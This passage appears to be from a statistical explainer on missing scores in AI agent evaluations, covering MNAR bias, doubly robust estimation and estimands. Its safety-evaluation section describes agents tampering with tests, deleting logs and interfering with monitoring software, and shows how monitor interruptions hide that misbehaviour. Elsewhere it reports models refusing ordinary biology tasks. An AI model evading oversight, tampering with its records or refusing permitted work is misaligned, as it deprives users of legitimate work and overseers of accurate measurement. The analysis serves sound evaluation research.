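The agent from Case A again succeeds on 80% of 500 easy tasks and 40% of 500 hard ones, so the true mean is 0.600. Graders still score 82% of easy runs and 45% of hard runs, but failures are now less likely than successes to be scored. On easy tasks, a success has a 90% chance of being scored and a failure has a 50% chance. On hard tasks, the chances are 75% and 25%.

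| Tasks | Scored runs | Successes among scored | Success rate among scored | Unscored runs | Successes among unscored | Success rate among unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 410 | 360 | 0.878 | 90 | 40 | 0.444 |
| Hard | 225 | 150 | 0.667 | 275 | 50 | 0.182 |
| All | 635 | 510 | 0.803 | 365 | 90 | 0.247 |

The evaluators see everything in this table except the last two columns. Their complete-case mean is 0.803. When both models fit the observed data exactly, the doubly robust estimate is the average of 0.878 and 0.667, or 0.772. Outcome regression and weighting also give 0.772.

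The bias formula gives 0.18 × (0.878 − 0.444) = 0.078 on easy tasks and 0.55 × (0.667 − 0.182) = 0.267 on hard tasks. The average is 0.172, which is the difference between the estimate of 0.772 and the true mean of 0.600. Hard tasks account for about three quarters of the bias because three times as many hard runs lack a score. The gap in mean score between scored and unscored runs is similar for easy and hard tasks.

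The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.737 to 0.808. With 100,000 runs instead of 1,000, it would run from 0.769 to 0.776, so the extra data would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong estimate.

Adjusting for difficulty removed all of the complete-case mean's error in Case A, but here it removes only 0.031 out of 0.203. The size of the adjustment reflects only the part of the error that X explains, so a change of three percentage points in the estimate doesn't show that the missing scores caused little error.

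Adjustment can make the estimate worse. Suppose graders score 50% of easy successes, 25% of easy failures, all hard successes and 60% of hard failures. The true mean is still 0.600, but the complete-case mean is 0.661. Successes are overrepresented among the scored runs, which raises the mean, but so are hard tasks, which partly offsets the increase. The doubly robust estimator corrects the mix of tasks, which removes the offset and raises the estimate to 0.708.

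### Why the true success rates do not fix the estimate

Suppose the evaluators know the agent's true success rates, 0.8 and 0.4, perhaps from an earlier evaluation with no missing scores. They use these rates as the outcome model, together with the correct propensities of 0.82 and 0.45. Both models are correct in the ordinary sense, and the predictions average 0.600.

The correction then moves the estimate away from the truth. At the predicted success rate of 80%, the 410 scored easy runs would include 328 successes, but they include 360. The prediction errors therefore sum to +32, and dividing by 0.82 gives +39.0. On hard tasks the errors sum to 150 − 90 = +60, and dividing by 0.45 gives +133.3. Together these corrections add 172.4 successes per 1,000 runs, so the estimate is 0.772 again.

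Under MAR this correction would be right, because scored easy runs would be representative of all easy runs, and a success rate of 87.8% among them would be good evidence that a prediction of 80% was too low. In Case B the prediction is accurate and the scored runs are unrepresentative, but the formula treats the whole discrepancy as error in the outcome model. With the correct P(R = 1 | X), *any* outcome model leads to 0.772 in large samples. The same property protected the estimate from a bad outcome model in Case A.

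Plain outcome regression with the same predictions would give 0.600. Evaluators with trustworthy outside rates should therefore treat a large correction as a possible sign of MNAR rather than apply it automatically. The sign depends on those outside rates, because an outcome model fitted on the scored runs would predict 0.878 and 0.667, and the correction would be zero.

### Every MNAR explanation has a MAR rival that fits as well

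The first example agent had two incompatible success rates that both fitted its evaluation data. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) argue in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any MNAR model an analyst fits has a similar alternative, a MAR model that makes exactly the same predictions about the observed data.

For a single score, the argument has three steps.

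1. At each value of X, split the model into the share of runs with a score, the distribution of scores among those runs, and the distribution of scores among the unscored runs.
2. Compute the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data. For an unscored run this means adding up the probabilities of every score it might have had. They sum to one, so the distribution of scores among unscored runs drops out.
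3. Replace that distribution with the one for scored runs at the same X. The likelihood is unchanged, and the new model is MAR.

Applied to Case B, this gives a second account of the same evaluation:

| | Case B | MAR counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, easy and hard | 0.800, 0.400 | 0.878, 0.667 |
| Chance of a score, easy success and easy failure | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Chance of a score, hard success and hard failure | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.45 |
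| Scored easy successes and failures | 360, 50 | 360, 50 |
| Scored hard successes and failures | 150, 75 | 150, 75 |
| Unscored easy and hard runs | 90, 275 | 90, 275 |
| Mean score | 0.600 | 0.772 |

No statistical test can distinguish the two columns, because a test can only use the three rows of counts, which are identical in both. The doubly robust estimate would be correct if the right-hand column described the agent.

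Miao (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Nonignorable Missing Data*, makes the same point by counting free parameters. Each easy run is a scored success, a scored failure, an unscored success or an unscored failure. The four proportions sum to one, so three of them are free. Of the easy runs, 72% are scored successes, 10% are scored failures and 18% have no score. These figures fix only two of the three free parameters, because they don't determine how the 18% divides between successes and failures.

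Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) had already proved a more general theorem in *Coarsening at random*. They studied an extension of MAR to data that are grouped or censored as well as missing, and showed that when the variables have finitely many possible values, the assumption places no restriction on the distribution of the observed data. Robins (2015), in *Non-ignorable Missing Data*, adds that MAR still determines the full distribution of the data, provided every case has some chance of being complete. MAR therefore produces a single answer, but no observed data could show it to be false. He also considers a model with a parameter for how strongly missingness depends on the outcome. If the rest of the model is flexible enough, every value of that parameter fits the data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer zero, which corresponds to MAR.

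*How the missing values get filled in*

The general recipe of Molenberghs and colleagues doesn't always produce a MAR model. It fills in missing values from the fitted model's distribution for all runs, scored and unscored together. For easy tasks in Case B, it gives the 90 unscored runs a success rate of 80%. The result fits the data but is not MAR, because the scored easy runs succeed 87.8% of the time. Filling in 87.8% instead does produce a MAR model, and Molenberghs and colleagues take the same approach in their own example with one incomplete outcome.

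Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, explain the difference. The general recipe yields a MAR model exactly when the original model meets a condition they call completion-invariant missingness. The condition holds if drawing each missing value from its true distribution given the observed values leaves the distribution of the complete data unchanged. When a case can be incomplete in only one way, as with a single score, the condition is equivalent to MAR. A MAR counterpart of an MNAR model must then have a different distribution of scores from the original, as in the table.

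When each run has several scores, doubly robust methods designed for MAR can rely on a weaker condition. In an example adapted from Morikawa and colleagues, each run has three independent checkpoints, each passed half the time. A third of the runs have complete records, a third are missing only the last result, and a third are missing the last two. The final checkpoint was passed in 75% of the runs missing only the last result and in 25% of those missing two. The data are MNAR because the pattern of gaps depends on a missing result, but the two deviations from 50% cancel. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the methods remain valid in such cases for quantities that describe all runs, though not for averages within one pattern of gaps. This result does not help evaluations with only one score per run.

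### What published tests of MAR actually test

Analysts can test MAR against MNAR, as in early tests by Diggle and Kenward (1994), but Molenberghs and colleagues stress that the conclusions hold only if the alternative model is true. For example, an analyst might assume that a continuous score follows a bell curve. If the observed scores have a thin upper tail, the analyst will conclude from the fitted model that high scores went missing. But the scores might simply be skewed, which would produce the thin tail even if missingness didn't depend on the score. The test assumes the bell curve, and the analyst can't fully check that assumption without the missing scores.

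Even parametric models for both the outcome and the missingness may not be enough to identify the parameters. Miao gives the example of a normally distributed outcome with a logistic model for the chance of observing it. This is a natural first choice, but the data do not always determine its parameters. *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) notes that parametric assumptions about both the outcome and the missingness can help with identification, but that the results are often sensitive to errors in those assumptions. Other tests that Morikawa and colleagues list rely on a parametric model of the missingness or on an instrumental variable, which here means an extra variable that is related to the outcome but, given the outcome, is unrelated to whether it is observed.

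The difficulty applies to individual predictions as well as averages. Conformal prediction puts a range around an individual prediction without assuming a particular distribution. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) explain in *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* that it works when outcomes are missing completely at random, and that a weighted version works under MAR if the propensities are known. Under MNAR, the observed outcomes can differ arbitrarily from the missing ones, so such ranges are generally impossible without further information.

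Comparing the covariates of scored and unscored runs, as Song and colleagues recommend for prediction-powered inference, would not expose the problem either. In Case B, the comparison would show that scores are missing more often for hard tasks. The evaluators would then fit a propensity model and weight the scored runs, making them half easy and half hard, like the full set. Every covariate would look balanced, but the estimate would still be 0.172 too high.

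### An experiment with known answers

Researchers can measure the bias directly if they start with complete data and hide some of it. Song and colleagues did this with 46,418 housing records that had both actual prices and predictions from satellite images. They drew labelled samples in which records above a price cutoff, set at the 60th or 80th percentile, were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be included as the rest. Records above the 60th percentile make up 40% of the data, but with a tenfold weight they would make up about 87% of a small labelled sample.

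Song and colleagues estimated regression coefficients relating price to income, night-time lights and road length. They compared an analysis of the labelled records alone with five forms of prediction-powered inference, including two that use cross-fitting to train their predictor on the labelled data. All six methods were biased. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger, but moving the cutoff had no clear effect. Some estimates were close to the true values, which the researchers attribute to chance.

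The original form of prediction-powered inference assumes that labels are missing completely at random, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of MNAR. A version with estimated propensities could have adjusted for the part of the selection that income, lights and roads predict, but not for the rest, because locations with identical covariates but different prices still had different chances of being labelled. The experiment also estimates coefficients rather than a mean, so its biases do not show how large the bias in a mean evaluation score would be.

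### "Missing not at random" in recommender systems

Some papers on recommender systems seem to contradict the bias formula. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) proposes a doubly robust estimator for data missing not at random and describes its performance estimates as unbiased. The system predicts the rating each user would give each item. The researchers want its average error over all user-item pairs, but they can compute the error only where a user left a rating. The error for each pair corresponds to the score Y.

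The theorem is correct, but its conditions are far more demanding than those of ordinary double robustness. In *Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, the slides for the paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues define the propensity as the probability of observing a rating given the covariates *and the rating itself*. In Case B, these propensities are 0.90 for easy successes, 0.50 for easy failures, 0.75 for hard successes and 0.25 for hard failures. Dividing the observed successes by their propensities gives the correct total: 360/0.90 + 150/0.75 = 600 successes in 1,000 runs. But evaluators cannot estimate the 0.90 from their own data, because they would need to know how many easy runs succeeded in total.

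The theorem's other route to an unbiased estimate requires imputed errors that are accurate for every user-item pair. An outcome model that is right on average does not qualify. Predicting 0.8 for every easy run is right on average, but it is off by 0.2 for each success and by 0.8 for each failure. Wang and colleagues give the bias as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i}\frac{\hat p_i-p_i}{\hat p_i}\,\big(e_i-\hat e_i\big)\right|$$

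where N is the number of pairs, p is the propensity given the rating, e is the actual error, and the hats mark estimates. Using Case B's scores for e, the true success rates for ê, and 0.82 and 0.45 for the estimated propensities, the result is 0.172. The lemma and the bias formula agree.

*Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) reports that Wang and colleagues, like an earlier group, estimated propensities partly from ratings that were missing completely at random. A random sample of this kind supplies the success rate among all easy runs, including unscored ones. If that rate were 80%, Bayes' rule would put the chance that an easy success is scored at 0.82 × 0.878 / 0.80 = 0.90. The same paper mentions a method that estimates propensities from MNAR ratings alone, by assuming that a few underlying patterns account for most of the table of propensities.

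The approach performed well with such propensities. Wang and colleagues reduced the mean squared error of a standard rating predictor from 1.257 to 0.990 on the Coat data set and from 1.891 to 0.966 on the Yahoo data set. Weighting alone reduced it to 1.093 and 0.989, respectively. In five simulations, their doubly robust estimator had between 37% and 68% of the bias of the best alternative. The bias never reached zero, as the lemma predicts when both the propensities and the imputed errors are somewhat wrong.

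This field also uses missing-data terms differently from Rubin. Wang and colleagues state that the plain average over observed ratings is unbiased if ratings are missing at random, but that requires ratings to be missing *completely* at random. Case A was MAR, and its complete-case mean was 0.658 instead of 0.600. *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* names the past recommendation policy as one of two causes of MNAR ratings. Under Rubin's definitions, however, if the policy chose items using only recorded features and users rated whatever it showed them, the ratings would be MAR given those features, and ordinary double robustness would apply. The other cause is that users prefer to rate things they like, which makes missingness depend on the rating itself, as it depends on success in Case B.

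## How AI evaluation scores go missing

Case B assumed that failures lacked scores more often than successes. In real evaluations, scores go missing at several points in a run, from a safeguard that blocks the prompt to a grader that returns no usable verdict. The cause determines how much of the transcript the evaluators still have and whether the missing scores break MAR or positivity (the condition that every kind of run has some chance of a score).

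### Blocked prompts

Some AI companies screen prompts with a classifier, a separate model that flags dangerous requests. If the classifier blocks a prompt, the tested model produces no output, so the evaluators have only the task, the prompt and a notice of the block.

In September 2026 LatchBio, which makes software for biology research, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release. Refusals were the most common result across 10,552 runs. The model refused every long-horizon task and nearly all tasks on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. Most refusals on biosecurity tasks came almost instantly, so LatchBio infers that an input classifier caused them.

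The refusal rate varied widely by topic. Tasks about pathogens, including those on antimicrobial resistance, almost always ended in a refusal. So did some less obviously risky tasks, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to drugs. Tasks about zebrafish or mice never ended in a refusal.

This kind of block depends only on the prompt, not on how the run would have gone. If X identifies the exact task, MAR holds, because R cannot depend on Y once the task is fixed. But if the classifier always blocks a task, that task can never get a score, and positivity fails. Evaluators can make positivity hold by using a coarser covariate, such as subject area, so that every group contains some scored runs. MAR then requires the blocked tasks in each group to be as hard, on average, as the others.

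That assumption is strong when only 7 of 100 tasks have answers. By the bias formula, the error is 0.93 times the gap in mean score between answered and unanswered tasks, so a gap of 20 percentage points would put the estimate off by almost 19 percentage points. LatchBio avoided this problem by not ranking Fable 5.1 numerically against the earlier Claude Opus 5. It said the comparison was difficult because the samples had shrunk and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

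Evaluators can also drop the affected tasks. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals. This restores positivity for the remaining tasks, but it changes the target to a mean over tasks that models will attempt.

### Stops in the middle of a task

Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had started the analysis. The median such run contained about 1,900 output tokens and four shell commands before it stopped. In 40% of these runs, the model had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. Evaluators can therefore see from the partial transcript what the model was doing, but usually not whether it would have succeeded.

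These stops can depend on the score, and they could remove either more successes or more failures. An agent that goes straight to the relevant data may trigger a safeguard sooner than one that wastes time on the wrong files, and then successes go missing more often. But an agent that struggles produces more text and opens more files, which gives the safeguard more chances to trigger, so failures might go missing more often. LatchBio's figures do not show which effect is larger.

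A safeguard can break MAR even if it stops runs at random. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of ending the run, whatever the agent does. A run that needs 50 steps finishes 61% of the time, and one that needs 150 steps finishes 22% of the time. If successful runs at a given difficulty tend to be shorter, successes get scores more often than failures. The same calculation helps explain why long tasks can lose positivity almost entirely. At a 2% chance per step, fewer than 2% of 200-step runs finish.

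Refusals also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested, while Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all except the biosecurity benchmarks. A propensity model fitted to one AI model's refusals may therefore be wrong for its successor, and evaluators who pool results from different harnesses need to include the harness in X.

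LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback, a second model that takes over when a safeguard blocks the first, so that users do not lose their progress. In an evaluation, a fallback replaces what would have been a missing score with one that partly reflects the second model's work. If the transcript does not show the switch, the data appear complete.

### Running out of time or tokens

An agent that reaches a time or token limit leaves a partial transcript and any files it has written. Evaluators can often score those files and compare the runs that hit the limit with the others, which would be impossible if the scores were missing.

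In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work scored from 0 to 100, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) stopped any run that reached five hours and scored whatever was in its output folder. These runs, 3.8% of the total, had a mean score of 20.7, compared with 33.2 for the rest.

| Tier | Mean score of runs that ended earlier | Mean score of runs at the limit | Gap in points | Share of runs at the limit |
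|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 6.4% |

The hardest tasks time out most often, which explains part of the overall 12.5-point gap, but gaps of 5.7 to 9.4 points remain within the tiers. If Sun and colleagues had discarded the runs that reached the limit, the scores would have been missing not at random given the tier. A doubly robust estimate that adjusted for tier would have been about 0.3 points too high, since the share of missing runs times the gap is between 0.26 and 0.36 in every tier. The error is small only because few runs time out. Adjusting for the individual task might reduce it further, since some tasks within a tier are slower and harder than others.

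Timeouts are far more common on Terminal-Bench. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of failed runs there ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code. Their graders scored the state in which each agent left its task, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed.

Discarding so many runs would change the results substantially. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks and 68% of its failures are timeouts. If the evaluators treat every timed-out run as missing, the success rate among the remaining runs is about 82%. An agent that fails quickly would get no boost, so the rule would favour slow agents.

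Timed-out agents may have been capable of the tasks despite their low pass rate at the limit. Buchanan and colleagues also raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher in the Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness, but most of that gap disappeared with the extra time. A timed-out run's score is therefore missing if the target is success with ample time, but not if the target is success within the limit.

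Some evaluators leave unfinished runs without a score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks and 5, 10 or 20 minutes to submit an answer. They averaged only the scores of completed runs. Completion rates ranged from 61.7% on a task about folding RNA to 95.3% on a set of astronomy questions.

They also repeated each configuration (a combination of model, instructions and time limit) five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. Covariates fixed before the run cannot explain that variation, because they were identical across the repeats. Whether a run finished could have depended on luck unrelated to the score, or on how well the attempt was going.

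The effect of extra time suggests that whether a run's score is missing depends on how the attempt went. For the small and medium-sized models, longer limits raised the completion rate but lowered the mean score of completed runs. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time lets these agents continue with an unproductive approach until they submit something. If so, the runs missing under the short limit were worse than the scored ones, and the short limit made those models look better than they were. The pattern largely holds among configurations that complete under every time limit, so a changing mix of configurations does not explain it. For the largest model, extra time raised both completion and scores.

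Generous time limits prevent most timeouts, but scores still go missing for other reasons. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and its maintainers report that the strongest models now rarely or never time out. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and runs that exceed the output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit both the time limit and the token limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

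### Crashes and failed calls

Agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with fixed limits on memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds them, the system may shut the container down. The evaluators then have the transcript up to the crash and often an error message.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from strict enforcement to no limit.

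Those gains came in two stages. In the first, up to three times the recommended resources, success rates varied by just under two points, which could be noise. Anthropic reports that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was never heading toward a correct solution. The totals alone cannot establish this, since success rates could also have risen by nearly two points if about half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded. The claim therefore rests on what the engineers saw in the runs.

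If crashed runs would have succeeded less often than the others, dropping them inflates the score. For example, if 5.8% of runs crash, none of those would have succeeded, and 60% of the rest succeed, the complete-case mean would be 3.5 percentage points too high.

Beyond three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, those runs would account for only 1.6 points of that rise. The rest must come from runs that would not have crashed under the tighter limit. Anthropic explains that extra memory lets agents use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. A resource limit therefore affects the scores themselves as well as which scores are missing, so correcting for missing data cannot convert results under one limit into results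 under another.

Crashes also depend on the agent's own choices. In one task, some models start by installing standard data science packages, which uses up the limited memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. The task and its difficulty are the same in both cases, so MAR fails if the choice of approach affects success and X does not include it.

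Failures that begin outside the run are less worrying. If a login error or a provider outage stops a run before the agent starts work, whether the score is missing is unlikely to depend on what the agent would have achieved. Such scores are close to missing completely at random, or at least missing at random given the provider and the time of day. Outages during a run are different because they are more likely to interrupt long runs.

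Evaluators often combine these causes in one category. In their analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of runs as infrastructure failures. The category included login errors and provider interruptions, but also sandbox crashes, which an agent can cause. If the excluded runs would have succeeded 10 percentage points less often than comparable included ones, a success rate based on the included runs would be 2.7 points too high. Separate counts for each cause would show how many of the excluded runs could bias the success rate.

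Sometimes evaluators have no record of why scores are missing. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) planned 20,160 outputs for *SlopBench*, a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, and obtained all but 232. They averaged the available outputs and kept no record of failed calls. Only 1.15% of outputs are missing overall, but they all come from 3 of the 18 models. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, or 29%, and has no observed scores for six of the 27 chat prompts.

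When Roongta and colleagues rescored the models using only the prompts that had complete data for every model, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. Seven models in the middle moved, all within their published margins of error. This comparison is fairer because every model is scored on the same prompts, but it cannot show how the missing outputs would have scored.

### Graders that return no verdict

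Many evaluations use a language model as the grader. If the grader declines to judge a run or returns output that the scoring software cannot read, the run gets no score, even if the tested agent finished normally and left a complete transcript.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 model graders on four judgement tasks and logged refusals separately from malformed answers. One task asked which of two passages was more relevant to a query. On this task, a grader listed as claude-sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and gave malformed output another 22.4% of the time, so nearly half of its responses were unusable. It refused nothing on the other three tasks. Of the other 24 graders, only Claude Opus 4.7 refused any relevance items (5.1%).

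The relevance passages come from a collection of COVID-19 research, so a biosecurity safeguard is a plausible cause of the missing verdicts. If the safeguard reacts only to the topic, the missing verdicts resemble blocked prompts, and the main danger is that some tasks never get a score. If it reacts to what the agent wrote, the verdict may be missing because of the answer. A detailed, correct answer about a pathogen may trigger a refusal when a vague one would not, in which case successes would lose their scores more often than failures.

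Malformed output is harder to interpret. A grader that sometimes ignores the required format loses scores for reasons that may be unrelated to the run. But if it tends to add explanations when a case is borderline, the loss depends on the quality of the answer. Scores lost to refusals or malformed output are easier to recover than those lost in the ways described earlier, since the evaluators have the whole transcript and can give it to another grader or to a person. *JudgeSense* counts refusals and formatting errors separately because they are different grader behaviors, even though both leave the scoring software without a score.

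### Are safety refusals missing completely at random?

In their framework for evaluating language models, Qu and colleagues treat safety refusals, slow connections and exceeded rate limits as causes of missing answers that are external to the model's ability. They simulate the missing answers by deleting answers completely at random.

Scores lost to refusals are missing completely at random (MCAR) only if every run has the same chance of a refusal. In LatchBio's tests, that chance ranged from zero on some topics to nearly one on others, and on one benchmark it was almost three times as high in one harness as in another. When claude-sonnet was the grader, all its refusals were on one task in four. These data rule out MCAR, but they don't show whether refusals are missing at random (MAR) given the task and harness.

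The grouping is more plausible for rate limits and slow connections, at least on the short question-and-answer benchmarks that Qu and colleagues study. In long agent runs, even these external failures depend on how many steps the agent takes.

The same appendix also gives safety mechanisms as a motive for simulating scores missing *not* at random. Qu and colleagues pick some questions at random and delete every incorrect answer to them, so a model that answers 60% of those questions correctly would have an observed success rate of 100%. They report that their method still ranks models well and estimates their underlying scores accurately. The simulation deletes wrong answers to the same questions for every model, which helps preserve the ranking, but real refusals can affect one model much more than another. In either case, a plain average of the observed answers would be wrong.

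### Why safety evaluations are most exposed

A safety evaluation often counts misbehaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making a pathogen or tampering with a test. Y is then 1 when the model misbehaves. Developers build safeguards to interrupt this behaviour, so the better a safeguard works, the more strongly R depends on Y.

Suppose an agent would misbehave in 100 of 1,000 runs if nothing interrupted it. A monitor ends 80 of those 100 runs before the misbehaviour is complete, and it also ends 18 of the other 900 by mistake. If the evaluators treat the interrupted runs as missing, they have 902 scores, 20 of which show misbehaviour. The observed rate is 2.2%, while the true rate is 10%. The runs are alike in everything known beforehand, so a doubly robust estimate would also be 2.2%. If the monitor caught 95 of the 100 runs instead, the observed rate would fall to 0.6%, although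 the agent would be just as likely to misbehave.

Misbehaviour can also leave gaps in the transcript that should record it, for example when an agent deletes log files, exhausts the container's memory or interferes with the monitoring software. Even if the transcript is intact, a model grader may refuse to read it because it contains dangerous material. In a safety evaluation, the input classifier, the monitor and the grader may all react to the behaviour that the evaluators want to count, whereas safeguards in an ordinary coding evaluation are unlikely to react to whether the agent succeeds or fails.

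Misbehaviour is often rare, so losing even a few scores is more serious. If evaluators find 5 cases in 980 scored runs, the 20 unscored runs could contain four times as many. On a coding benchmark with a 50% success rate, 20 unscored runs could hardly change the conclusion.

Evaluators with special access can switch off the external safeguards. This prevents blocked prompts and interruptions by a monitor, but the model may still refuse and the agent may still damage its records. The results then describe the model without those safeguards, which may not be what the evaluators want to measure. In some safety tests, a refusal is the desired behaviour and counts as an outcome, so evaluators must first decide whether to score refusals or treat them as missing.

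The argument for greater exposure rests mainly on how safeguards work. LatchBio's results are consistent with it, since biosecurity tasks had some of the highest refusal rates. But LatchBio counted refusals, not misbehaviour, so its data cannot show how large the bias in a misbehaviour rate would be.

### The causes compared

The last column assumes that X contains the task and the harness but nothing that happened during the run.

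| Cause | What the evaluators still have | Link to the score | Condition that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks the prompt | Task, prompt, notice of the block | None once the task is fixed | Positivity, for tasks it always blocks |
| Model or safeguard stops mid-task | Partial transcript | Likely, in either direction | MAR; also positivity if every run of a task stops |
| Time or tokens run out | Transcript up to the limit, files the agent wrote | Strong: these runs score lower | MAR, if the evaluators leave the runs unscored |
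| Container exceeds its resources | Transcript up to the crash, error message | Likely: depends on the agent's approach | MAR |
| Outage or login error before the agent starts | Time, provider, error message | Unlikely | Usually neither |
| Grader refuses | Complete transcript | Possible: depends on what the agent wrote | MAR, if it reacts to the answer; positivity, if it always refuses a topic |
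| Scoring software cannot read the verdict | Complete transcript, grader's raw output | Uncertain, perhaps stronger for borderline answers | Neither if formatting errors are random; otherwise MAR |

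## Deciding what a refusal or timeout counts as

Whether a refusal or timeout counts as a failure or as missing data depends on what evaluators want to estimate. If they want to know how often users get a finished task, it is a failure and no data are missing. But if they want to know how often the underlying model could have done the task, the score is missing, because the run doesn't show whether the model could have done it. Evaluators therefore have to choose what to estimate before they can tell whether they need a doubly robust estimator.

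### Four targets

In a hypothetical evaluation, a safeguard stops 200 of an agent's 1,000 runs. The agent succeeds in 560 of the 800 runs it completes. Without the safeguard, it would also have succeeded in 80 of the 200 stopped runs. A weaker fallback model succeeds in 60 of those 200. Let R be 1 for a completed run and 0 for a stopped one, Y the agent's score on the run, or the score it would have had without the stop, and F the fallback's score.

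| Target | Formula | Value | Does a stop leave a score missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success as deployed | E[RY] | 56% | No, the run scores 0 |
| Success without stops | E[Y] | 64% | Yes |
| Success among completed runs | E[Y \| R = 1] | 70% | No, the run is outside the target |
| Success with the fallback | E[RY + (1 − R)F] | 62% | No, if the fallback finishes |

For a timeout, the corresponding targets are success within the time limit, success with more time, success among runs that finish, and success when another system takes over.

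The evaluators can find three of the four values by counting. For success as deployed, a doubly robust estimator that treated refusals as missing would discard 200 known zeros and, with no useful covariates, return 70% instead of 56%. Doubly robust estimation could still help with other missing scores, such as those lost when a grader crashed after the agent finished, because those runs have a real but unknown score.

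A refusal or timeout itself creates missing data only when the target is the success rate if no run had stopped early. A doubly robust estimator is relevant for this target, but it requires positivity and data that are missing at random. Without useful covariates, it again gives 70%, which is 6 percentage points too high for this target.

The complete-case mean is a biased estimate of what the success rate would be if no run ended in a refusal or timeout, but it is the right estimate of success among completed runs. With that second target, however, the system's refusals determine which runs count, so a model that refused every task it would otherwise have failed would score 100%.

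Success with the fallback has a value for every run, so it needs no correction for missing data either. But it measures two models together, and the weaker one may account for much of a high score.

### Intercurrent events in clinical trials

Planners of drug trials face the same choice when patients stop taking the drug, switch to another medicine or die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, addressed it in 2019 in E9(R1), an addendum to its guideline on trial statistics. These are *intercurrent events*, the addendum's term for events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Under E9(R1), planners should define the *estimand*, the quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method of analysis. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome,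 the summary measure and the handling of each intercurrent event.

E9(R1) separates intercurrent events from missing data. Data are missing if they would be meaningful for the target but nobody collected them. A blood pressure reading is missing if the patient skipped that day's clinic visit, but not if the patient had died, because then there was no blood pressure to collect.

The addendum describes five strategies for handling an intercurrent event:

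- *Composite variable.* The event becomes part of the outcome. A patient who needs rescue medication counts as a treatment failure, just as a refusal counts as a failure in success as deployed.
- *Hypothetical.* The target is the outcome in a scenario where the event did not happen, as in success without stops.
- *Treatment policy.* The outcome counts whatever happened on the way, including any rescue medication. Success with the fallback follows this strategy.
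- *Principal stratum.* The target covers only patients who would, or would not, have the event under a given treatment. This is a more careful version of success among completed runs.
- *While on treatment.* Only the outcome up to the event counts. An evaluator might give partial credit to an agent that had passed six of ten tests when its time ran out.

A single trial can use different strategies for different events, and so can an evaluation. For example, it could count refusals as failures and estimate what the scores would have been without server outages. Only the outages would then leave missing scores, and MAR is much easier to defend for them.

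### When "the score it would have had" is unclear

One objection to the hypothetical strategy is that an event can fail to happen in many ways, each with a different outcome. Under E9(R1), planners should therefore describe the scenario precisely. In an AI evaluation, how easy this is depends on what stopped the run.

When an external classifier blocks an answer, the missing answer is easy to define, because someone with enough access could run the same model on the same prompt with the classifier switched off. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with additional guardrails. If Fable 5's classifiers block a question, Mythos 5's answer would be a reasonable stand-in. Outside evaluators could not get that answer, because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly.

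A refusal by the model itself is harder to classify, because the same network produces both the refusals and the answers. Evaluators could reword the prompt, retrain the model to comply or insist on a guess, but each method changes something besides the refusal, and none of the resulting scores is obviously the real one. In *JMed48k*, GPT-5 models sometimes declined to answer exam questions after the images were removed, because the figure was missing. A forced guess could be scored, but declining may have been the better response. The benchmark examines forced guesses separately from its main results.

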